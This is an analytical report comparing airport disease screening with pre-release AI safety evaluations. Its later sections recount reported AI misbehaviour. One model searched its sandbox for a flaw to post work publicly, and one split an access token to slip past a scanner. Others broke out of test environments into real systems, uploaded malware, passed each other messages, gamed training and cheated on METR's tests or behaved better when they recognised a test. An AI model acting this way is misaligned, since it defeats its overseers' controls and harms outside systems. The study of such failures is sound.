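The share of infected people who know they were exposed varies widely between diseases. In the case reports that Gostic and colleagues collected for their 2015 model, 86% of Ebola patients knew of an exposure, compared with 29% of patients with pandemic influenza. For Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, nobody had established which exposures put people at risk outside hospitals, so the model sets the share at zero and its questionnaire catches no one with MERS. The risky exposures are often still unknown for a newly discovered disease when governments are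 deciding whether to screen for it. In February 2020, Gostic and colleagues assumed that only 5% to 40% of travellers with COVID-19 would know they had been exposed.

Nobody had measured how many travellers answer honestly, so in 2015 Gostic and colleagues worked backwards from the influenza screening at Sydney and Auckland, which found 3 of 45 and 4 of 69 infected arrivals. They assumed that a quarter of infected people knew of their exposure, the low end of an estimate from China:

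Sydney: 3 ÷ (0.25 × 45) ≈ 0.27

Auckland: 4 ÷ (0.25 × 69) ≈ 0.23

They settled on 25% as a rough upper bound. The figure is very rough because Auckland's cabin crew had asked passengers about symptoms, not exposure. If it is right, a questionnaire would catch about 22% of infected travellers for Ebola (0.86 × 0.25) and about 7% for pandemic influenza (0.29 × 0.25).

### Why a second check adds little

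Since one check misses so many people, it seems natural to add another. In Quilty and colleagues' main scenario, travellers pass a scanner before departure and another on arrival. The exit check catches 44 of the 100, the entry check catches nine more, and 46 get through. (The figures add up to 99 because of rounding.)

The first scanner should have caught most of the nine. If it flagged 44 people at 86% sensitivity, about 51 had a fever at departure and it missed seven. A second scanner of the same quality would catch six of those seven, so only about three of the nine fell ill on the way.

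Of the 46 people both checks miss, the model's inputs imply that roughly 17 never develop symptoms, 27 are still incubating when they land, and one or two have a fever that both scanners miss. Perfect scanners at both airports would therefore catch only those one or two. The others have no fever at either airport, so a third or fourth scanner would miss them too. Any two tests that rely on the same sign, including tests of AI models, will both miss the cases that don't show it.

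The second scan may catch even fewer than six people. The model treats the two scans as independent, but a traveller whose medicine hid a fever at departure may well take another dose on the plane. Gostic and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with questionnaires in their 2015 model, which allows a traveller who lied at departure to tell the truth on arrival.

How much an entry check finds also depends on who was allowed to board. Bays, Bennett and Finnie (2021), in *What effect might border screening have on preventing the importation of COVID-19*, conclude that even a perfect test on arrival, meaning one that catches everyone who has finished incubating, would detect at most 8.8% of infected travellers. That is far below Quilty and colleagues' 53%, but Bays and colleagues assume that everyone who could have been caught before departure has already stayed behind, either too ill to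 fly or stopped at exit screening. The entry check can then find only those whose incubation ends during the flight.

That is a small group, because the longest flights in the model last 13 hours and COVID-19 takes about five days to incubate. Quilty and colleagues' inputs give much the same answer, since a half-day flight is about a tenth of a 5.2-day incubation period. Most of Bays and colleagues' other assumptions make screening look better than it is: everyone eventually becomes detectable, nobody hides symptoms and every passenger is checked. In their results for other diseases, screening catches a smaller share of infections when incubation is longer, with best cases of 34.8% for influenza, 9.7% for SARS and 3.0% for Ebola.

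Pitman, Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption about boarding in *Entry screening for severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or influenza* (2005). They estimated that entry screening in Britain would remove at most 9% of travellers with SARS. For influenza, their average was under 10%, well below Bays and colleagues' best case. A passenger infected two days before a ten-hour flight had a 50% chance of falling ill on board, but most flights to Britain were much shorter.

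In Mabey and colleagues' Ebola model, the share of infected travellers found by entry screening depends heavily on whether people with symptoms can board. For a 13-hour journey from West Africa to London via Paris or Brussels, screening finds 13% of infected travellers if everyone with symptoms has been kept off the plane, and 43% if they can fly.

| Model | Infection | Who can board? | Share of infected arrivals caught |
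|---|---|---|---|
| Quilty and colleagues | COVID-19 | Anyone fit to travel | 53% |
| Quilty and colleagues | COVID-19 | Anyone the exit scanner misses | 16% (9 of 56) |
| Bays and colleagues | COVID-19 | Only people with no detectable infection | 8.8% at most |
| Mabey and colleagues | Ebola | Anyone, with or without symptoms | 43% |
| Mabey and colleagues | Ebola | Only people without symptoms | 13% |

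In practice some ill people board, as Japan's quarantine officers found in 2009, so 8.8% is too low to be a general upper limit for entry screening. It is a fair estimate of what an entry check adds when the exit check has worked.

### Checking at departure instead

If most infections that are detectable at arrival were already detectable at departure, it makes sense to screen at departure first, which also takes far fewer airports. Khan, Eckhardt and colleagues, in *Entry and exit screening of airline travellers during the A(H1N1) 2009 pandemic*, traced the itineraries of the 583,774 people who began a journey in Mexico in May 2009 and flew abroad. Exit screening at 36 Mexican airports would have covered all of them, and six of those airports would have covered about 90%. Screening the same people as they got off direct flights would have required officials at 82 airports in 26 countries.

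Waiting until arrival to screen these travellers would have gained little. The incubation period for the 2009 influenza is about two days, but 78% of them were due to finish flying within six hours and 91% within twelve.

Countries with an outbreak still have weak reasons to screen departing travellers. Khan and colleagues note that exit screening takes staff from a health system already under strain, while other countries get the benefit. Airports also tend to set up their passport and customs controls for arrivals. Khan and colleagues suggest that unaffected countries should help pay for exit checks, in their own interest. ECDC staff who visited the main airports of Kinshasa and Kampala during the 2026 Ebola outbreak judged that exit screening there could keep people with symptoms off planes and discourage ill people from travelling.

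Gostic and colleagues (2015) rate entry screening somewhat more highly, because they expect exit checks to miss some infected travellers. An arrival check helps most when travellers leave a country with few health workers to spare and arrive in one with plenty. Even then, it mainly makes up for a poor exit check, and it still finds few of the people who are incubating an infection.

### Why a growing epidemic is harder to screen

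Quilty and colleagues assumed that infected travellers were equally likely to be at any stage of infection. That is reasonable for an epidemic of steady size. In a growing one, more people caught the infection yesterday than a week ago, so a larger share of infected travellers are still incubating.

Suppose that an infection incubates for five days and that people can travel for another nine before they become too ill. In a steady epidemic, 9 ÷ 14 or 64% of infected travellers are past incubation. If new infections double every five days, there are twice as many people infected today as five days ago, and the share falls:

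share past incubation = (2^(−5/5) − 2^(−14/5)) ÷ (1 − 2^(−14/5)) ≈ 0.42

With the earlier values of 83% and 86%, the check's sensitivity drops from about 46% to 30%, even though the disease and the scanner are the same. China's epidemic was still growing when Quilty and colleagues published their estimate, which is another reason 53% was optimistic.

Gostic and colleagues built their 2015 model around this effect. They simulated groups of 50 infected travellers for each of six infections: two kinds of influenza, SARS, MERS, Ebola and Marburg, a virus related to Ebola. Each traveller was screened at departure and again after a 24-hour journey. Both screenings used a fever scan, which caught 70% of fevers, and a questionnaire, which 25% of people who knew they had been exposed answered honestly. Travellers who failed any one of these tests were caught.

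Even in a stable epidemic, the arrival check missed half to three-quarters of the infected people who completed their flights. Exit and entry checks together missed at least a quarter of the infected travelers who set out, and a larger share in a growing epidemic.

Epidemic growth also affected which test detected the most infected travellers. For influenza, which has a short incubation period, fever scans caught most of those detected whether or not the epidemic was growing. For Ebola, Marburg and SARS, the questionnaire caught at least half of those detected while the epidemic was growing, because so many infected travellers had no fever yet. Once the epidemic stabilised, fever scans caught more. SARS has a median incubation period close to that of influenza, but some patients take much longer than the median to fall ill, and in the model these late cases make it behave more like Ebola.

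Screeners at real airports have mostly caught a smaller share of infected travellers than the model predicted. It predicted that screeners in Sydney would catch 32% of infected arrivals in 2009, but they caught 7%. For Ebola it predicted about half, but American and British screeners caught none of the three infected travellers who arrived between August 2014 and January 2015, though three is too few to prove much. The model did match the 6% caught in Auckland, but Gostic and colleagues had used Auckland's result to estimate how many travellers answer honestly, so that match doesn't test the model. They describe their predictions as plausible best cases.

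### The 2020 estimates for COVID-19

When Gostic and colleagues applied the model to COVID-19 in February 2020, they did not know what share of infections were too mild to cause a fever or a cough. They tried 5%, 25% and 50%, and varied the other inputs across 1,000 simulations of 30 infected travellers each.

In a growing epidemic, checks at both departure and arrival caught a median of 30% of infected travellers (95% range 10% to 53%) when 5% of infections were assumed to be too mild to notice, the most favourable figure. When half were assumed to be too mild to notice and travellers were checked only at departure, screening caught about one in ten. In a stable epidemic, with the middle figure of 25%, an arrival check alone caught roughly a third, and checks at both ends caught nearly half.

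The model also records why each traveller got through. Even in the favourable case, nearly two-thirds had no detectable symptoms and did not know they had been exposed, so no scanner or question could have found them. Better equipment or more honest answers could have caught only a small share of those missed.

Early reports of real cases are consistent with this. Among 104 imported COVID-19 cases for which both dates were known, 72% fell ill after the day they travelled and another 14% on the day itself. These figures include only diagnosed cases, and screening or illness may have kept some visibly sick people at home, which would raise the 72%. Even so, a symptom check on the day of travel probably could not have caught most of these cases.

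Catching 30% of infected arrivals also does little to delay the first undetected case. If each infected traveller has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance of catching the first two is 9%. In the full simulations of a growing epidemic, that chance was between 2% and 11%, depending on the checks and the share of mild infections, and the chance of catching at least the first three never exceeded 4%.

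### Laboratory tests at the airport

A laboratory test for the virus can find infected people who have no symptoms, whom even a better thermal scanner would miss. But it also misses recent infections, because for some time after infection there is too little virus to detect. *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests* simulates 5,000 infected travellers each for SARS, COVID-19, influenza A and Ebola. Screening helped most against influenza A, where it delayed an outbreak at the destination by 11.1 days on average, though the delay varied widely between simulations.

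Tianjin, in northern China, tested arriving passengers for COVID-19 and then isolated them. *Acute respiratory infection (COVID-19) risk prediction in travelers* reports that officials there found about 1,300 infected people between March 2020 and July 2022. Very few had declared that they were unwell, and 565 were detected only during isolation, after passing the test at customs. Some of the 565 may have caught the virus on the journey or in isolation, but others had probably landed too soon after infection for the test to detect it.

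## What have pre-release evaluations of AI models caught, and what have they missed?

Airports counted the travellers they screened, but AI developers have published no similar count of the models they evaluated. The closest we have to a record of how often evaluations catch problems is the cases that became public through company posts, news reports and a lawsuit. Nearly all of them date from 2026.

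A test result counts as a catch here only if it led the developer to delay a release, narrow it or add safeguards. Developers also publish many results alongside releases that go ahead as planned. Readers may learn something about a model from those results, but publishing them doesn't remove any risk.

### Decisions that tests may have changed

| Model | What the developer did | Did a safety test cause it? |
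|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models unnamed | Faced two formal requests for a delay from a board committee | Unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Released it to selected partners first | Partly; the US government asked for this |
| OpenAI Astra | Paused some training and rebuilt its controls | Partly; a security breach also contributed |
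| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | Undid three days of training | Yes, but the signs appeared during training |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Gave it to vetted security experts first | Probably |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Pro | Delayed release | No; the problem was its coding |

Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a release. In May 2026, he testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions had held up a model many other times, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI-policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that nobody outside knows when the committee used its powers or why. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but it doesn't show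 that an evaluation caught anything, since missing data rather than an alarming test score could have prompted the requests.

GPT-5.6 is a clearer case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's rules require safeguards before release at that level, so the assessment had a consequence. It doesn't confirm that the models had reached High, because OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High when it can't rule that out. The company also concluded that none of the three was High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It reported that result but took no further action because of it.

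The government's part in the limited first release is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), officials asked OpenAI to limit the release after it showed them what the models could do. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wider release, but argued that such a process should not become the default because it keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems. The general release followed on 9 July. Officials evidently reacted to the models' abilities, but no published threshold connects those abilities to the request.

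OpenAI undertook its August overhaul because of a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and because its own models had caused the July breach at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain notes that the *Preparedness Framework* lists no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level. The threshold prompted a response, but OpenAI had to improvise it. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the overhaul, and has since released Astra.

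Anthropic's best-documented catch came well before any release gate. In February 2026, its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. Anthropic had noticed a similar tendency in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only late in training.

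Google held back Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google first gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to avoid misuse by hackers, and wanted testers' feedback before a wider release. The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for the wider release. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's view of the model's abilities clearly shaped the rollout, but it is less certain whether a particular test result did.

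Companies can delay a release for reasons other than safety, so a delay alone is weak evidence that an evaluation caught a safety problem. In July, Outlook Business reported that Google had postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro because of problems with its coding.

### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes an evaluation is inconclusive because the measurement fails. This happened when METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work.

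Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
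|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, and METR (2026) considers none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but after the independent measurement failed to produce a robust estimate, METR based it on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on an extrapolation of the long-term trend in AI abilities.

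METR had unusually good access, including to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails. Its confidentiality agreement would have let OpenAI block any conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. It published the results on 26 June, the day the limited preview began, and there is no sign that they altered the release.

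METR was also reassured that Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested the company would also notice something worse. A future model with fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A low yield from airport screening is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that few travellers were infected or that screening missed them. METR adds that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't settle the question for a model, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

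### The long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one clear miss in detail. In spring 2026, OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. After putting the model through its existing evaluations, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI reports that the model then behaved in ways those evaluations had not captured.

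In one failure, OpenAI was testing the model internally on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

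OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and OpenAI could not undo the leak. Six later record entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm, since the method was useful.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It openly described this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI's controls judged actions one at a time, and each step might have looked acceptable alone.

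OpenAI paused internal access. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

In these replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. A model's behaviour also varies by chance, so a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original bad action, and a clean replay may be partly luck. The severity ratings may also partly reflect luck. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed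 only because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and, by 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. It concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model might do, so limited, monitored use should accompany testing. That conclusion suits a company that wants its models used, but the episode supports it, because staff found the failures only by using the model.

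### Harm during the tests themselves

Unlike taking a traveller's temperature, an AI evaluation can cause the kind of harm it is meant to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped from their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many of them were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release.

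OpenAI had missed several early signs. Copies of its models that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and one team noticed later that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. Not For Private Gain adds that responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later, the same day it published its account of the long-running model.

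OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in much of its training and internal use, but not in these evaluations. This weakens METR's reassurance from June, which was based partly on the extent of OpenAI's internal monitoring. When METR published that reassurance, the models had been exchanging messages for more than six weeks.

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident, from January. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the partner had left it open by mistake.

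Anthropic first thought these were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued their task even when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

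In these incidents, each model worked alone and stuck to the exercise it had been given, and none tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Problems found in models already in use

Ordinary release testing also failed in the Anthropic incidents. The company writes that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It discovered the Mythos 5 incident in July, when customers already had the model, and did not find the January incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, until August. Some of the evidence was in the records of tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of those records.

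Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its released models add protection that these tests lacked. It calculates, for example, that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Mythos 5 is an exception, because partners with access use it without the cyber safeguards.

GPT-5.6 Sol also played a small part in the Hugging Face breach. Around the time of Sol's general release, copies of the model reproduced one of the attacks and put some of the platform's private test data in a public dataset. The model may have been less likely to do this for ordinary users. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

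The government's June restrictions on Anthropic are a more ambiguous case. The company responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Outlook Business reports that the government lifted the restrictions later that month, after the company had added safeguards. Anthropic's own pre-release checks may have passed models with too little protection. But the extra safeguards may just have been a condition for lifting the restrictions, so the case isn't a confirmed miss.

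### Is release still the barrier that matters?

After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". His reason, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, is that a smart, misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training as well as before release. This would give organisations like his a larger role, though his argument may still be right.

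The events of 2026 support his view on harm that a model causes by its own actions. To cause such harm, a model needs only tools and a way out of its environment, and it may have both long before any customer sees it. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was never due for a release decision, so even a perfect release gate would not have covered it. Developers also tend to run their newest models internally with fewer safeguards than they apply to the models they offer customers.

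The claim is much weaker for harm that people do with a model's help. A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack generally needs access to the model, which release provides. Release also multiplies the number of people who can try, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model.

Hacking tests are also unrepresentative of what goes on inside a company. Anthropic points out that these tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles and that testers run them many thousands of times. The record therefore shows that internal work needs its own gate, but not that internal use is now more dangerous than release.

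Earlier testing would not have been enough to prevent the breach either, which happened during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

### How the developers changed their checks

Both companies have moved some of their controls earlier. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. eWeek reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The 898 tasks in the test that led to the breach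 included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and some of its training, while it added protections. It now blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. It has also asked outside testers to follow new rules:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
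- Have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- Phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that could turn out to be false.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules make testing safer but don't necessarily make it better at finding dangerous models, so Anthropic has also added evaluations based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. It also acknowledges that its tests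 covered these incidents only after they happened, and that other gaps probably remain.

Checks before internal deployment still depend mostly on company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to models that only its staff use, while its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* largely covers models released outside the company. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under California law for failing to follow the newer framework. The legal pressure is therefore weakest on internal use, where much of the harm described here occurred.

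Time pressure makes pre-release evaluation harder. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. They also depend on developers' goodwill for access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither is stopping.

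### Why nobody can compute the sensitivity

Calculating a release gate's sensitivity requires knowing how many dangerous models it missed. Suppose both of the delays Kolter described involved dangerous models. If OpenAI's gate missed no others, its sensitivity would be 2 ÷ 2, or 100%. If it missed two, its sensitivity would be 50%, and if it missed 18, 10%. The public record doesn't show how many it missed, or whether the delayed models were dangerous. The gate's yield can't be calculated either, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many models the committee reviewed.

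Auckland's estimate relied on a national case count. AI has no equivalent, partly because there is no agreed definition of a case. A model that takes a harmful action in 30% of simulated runs is not clearly safe, but it is less bad than one that does so in 80%. METR could not even establish how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

Safeguards complicate the count further. When a developer flags a model, adds protections and releases it, and no disaster follows, we can't tell from that outcome whether the model was dangerous and the protections worked, or the flag was a false alarm.

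The known misses also depend on who has looked. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked the set of runs that contained the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If those four are all there were, the first search had a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 99%. That figure describes one company's search for past break-ins. Measuring the sensitivity of its release gate would require an equally thorough search for dangerous properties in every model that had passed.

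## Why can a dangerous model pass its tests?

A developer that releases a model because it scored low on tests of dangerous ability is assuming that the model lacks whatever it did not show. That inference depends on several premises. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify the first three below, and the argument needs the other two as well:

1. The testers have thought of every serious way in which the model could cause harm.
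2. A model that could cause the harm would also succeed at the test tasks.
3. The testers have drawn out as much ability as anyone else will.
4. The model tries as hard and behaves the same way in a test as it does outside one.
5. The model that people use, with its tools, is the same as the one the testers examined.

A model that scores low on the tests can't cause the harm if all five are true, but it may be dangerous if even one is false.

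Barnett and Thiergart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers could in principle justify the first three premises for misuse, because testers need only find what human attackers would find. For a model that causes harm without a person directing it, testers would have to reach the limit of its abilities and foresee methods that no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have done this.

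### Abilities that appear after the test

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, before releasing it, but what the model can do still depends on what people connect to it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a standard hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result greatly understated what the model could do, although these were exercises, and even the 100% doesn't show that it could break into well-defended systems.

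People who download an open-weight model can also make it more dangerous by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models from two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous ability was greater in larger models. The models had fairly simple safeguards, and the study estimated dangerous ability partly from harmless questions, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, testing only the version that refuses becomes more misleading as open-weight models get larger.

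Some behaviour appears only when a model works for much longer than it did in its tests, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A model could also change by learning from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its parameters as people use it. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies them. After six months it refuses much less, though nobody has attacked it. Its original test results no longer show how it behaves.

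Continual testing would not fully solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, and logging what it learns. In January 2026, the initiative thought such learning was still a long way off for leading models, so the warning is about future systems.

Of the five causes, an ability that appears after the test is most like an infection still incubating at the border. But an infection develops without anyone's help, usually within days, while a frozen model gains abilities only when someone gives it new tools, more training or longer tasks. The developer of a closed model can therefore test again before making such a change itself. It has less control over tools that outsiders build, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about them.

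*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish the conditions under which they obtained a test result, so that others know what they did and did not try. For an open-weight model, developers need to do their elicitation before release.

### Weak tests and short visits

A model may already have a dangerous ability when it is tested, but the testers may fail to elicit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks where models use tools, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. An older model could therefore score higher than its successor if it were tested more carefully.

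Developers know about this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one in which the company promises to train the model further on the ability being tested and to connect it to whatever tools improve its performance most. The company says its effort should match the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The study gives this part of the policy 75% but found that it lacked detail on what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing it would spend on the extra training.

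Tests also stop being informative when models solve nearly all the tasks, a problem testers call saturation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this made METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of these it had guessed how long a person would need. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that distinguishing between levels of ability in this range had become very hard.

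Harder tests are expensive. Axios reports that a company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a tougher hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the test.

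Outside testers may also have little opportunity to run their tests. They get only days with some models, and they often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. That limit rules out large experiments and repeated attempts at hard tasks, which testers need to find an ability that shows up only occasionally.

Even when a developer gives outside evaluators good access, the public may not be able to check the evaluators' conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. That is better than a silent redaction,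 but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

A weak AI test is like a thermal scanner that misses fevers. Researchers could check the Christchurch scanner against an ear thermometer, but AI testers have no comparable second instrument. They learn how much ability a test missed only if someone later gets the same model to do more.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes a test less reliable only if the model then behaves differently. Studies have measured recognition more clearly than the change in behaviour.

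Newer models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Their scores mean that, given one record of each kind, a model would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, but this assumes the models answered honestly.

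Models mention being tested much less often when nobody asks them about it. In one set of tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces, under every condition. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 10% to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. These rates depend heavily on the test and exclude cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

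In 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the choices changed or in which direction. That is a serious gap, because readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit's results, or even whether the model behaved better or worse than it would have otherwise.

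One small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered a single task. If the result held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 could easily recognise would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating.

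Other findings are more reassuring:

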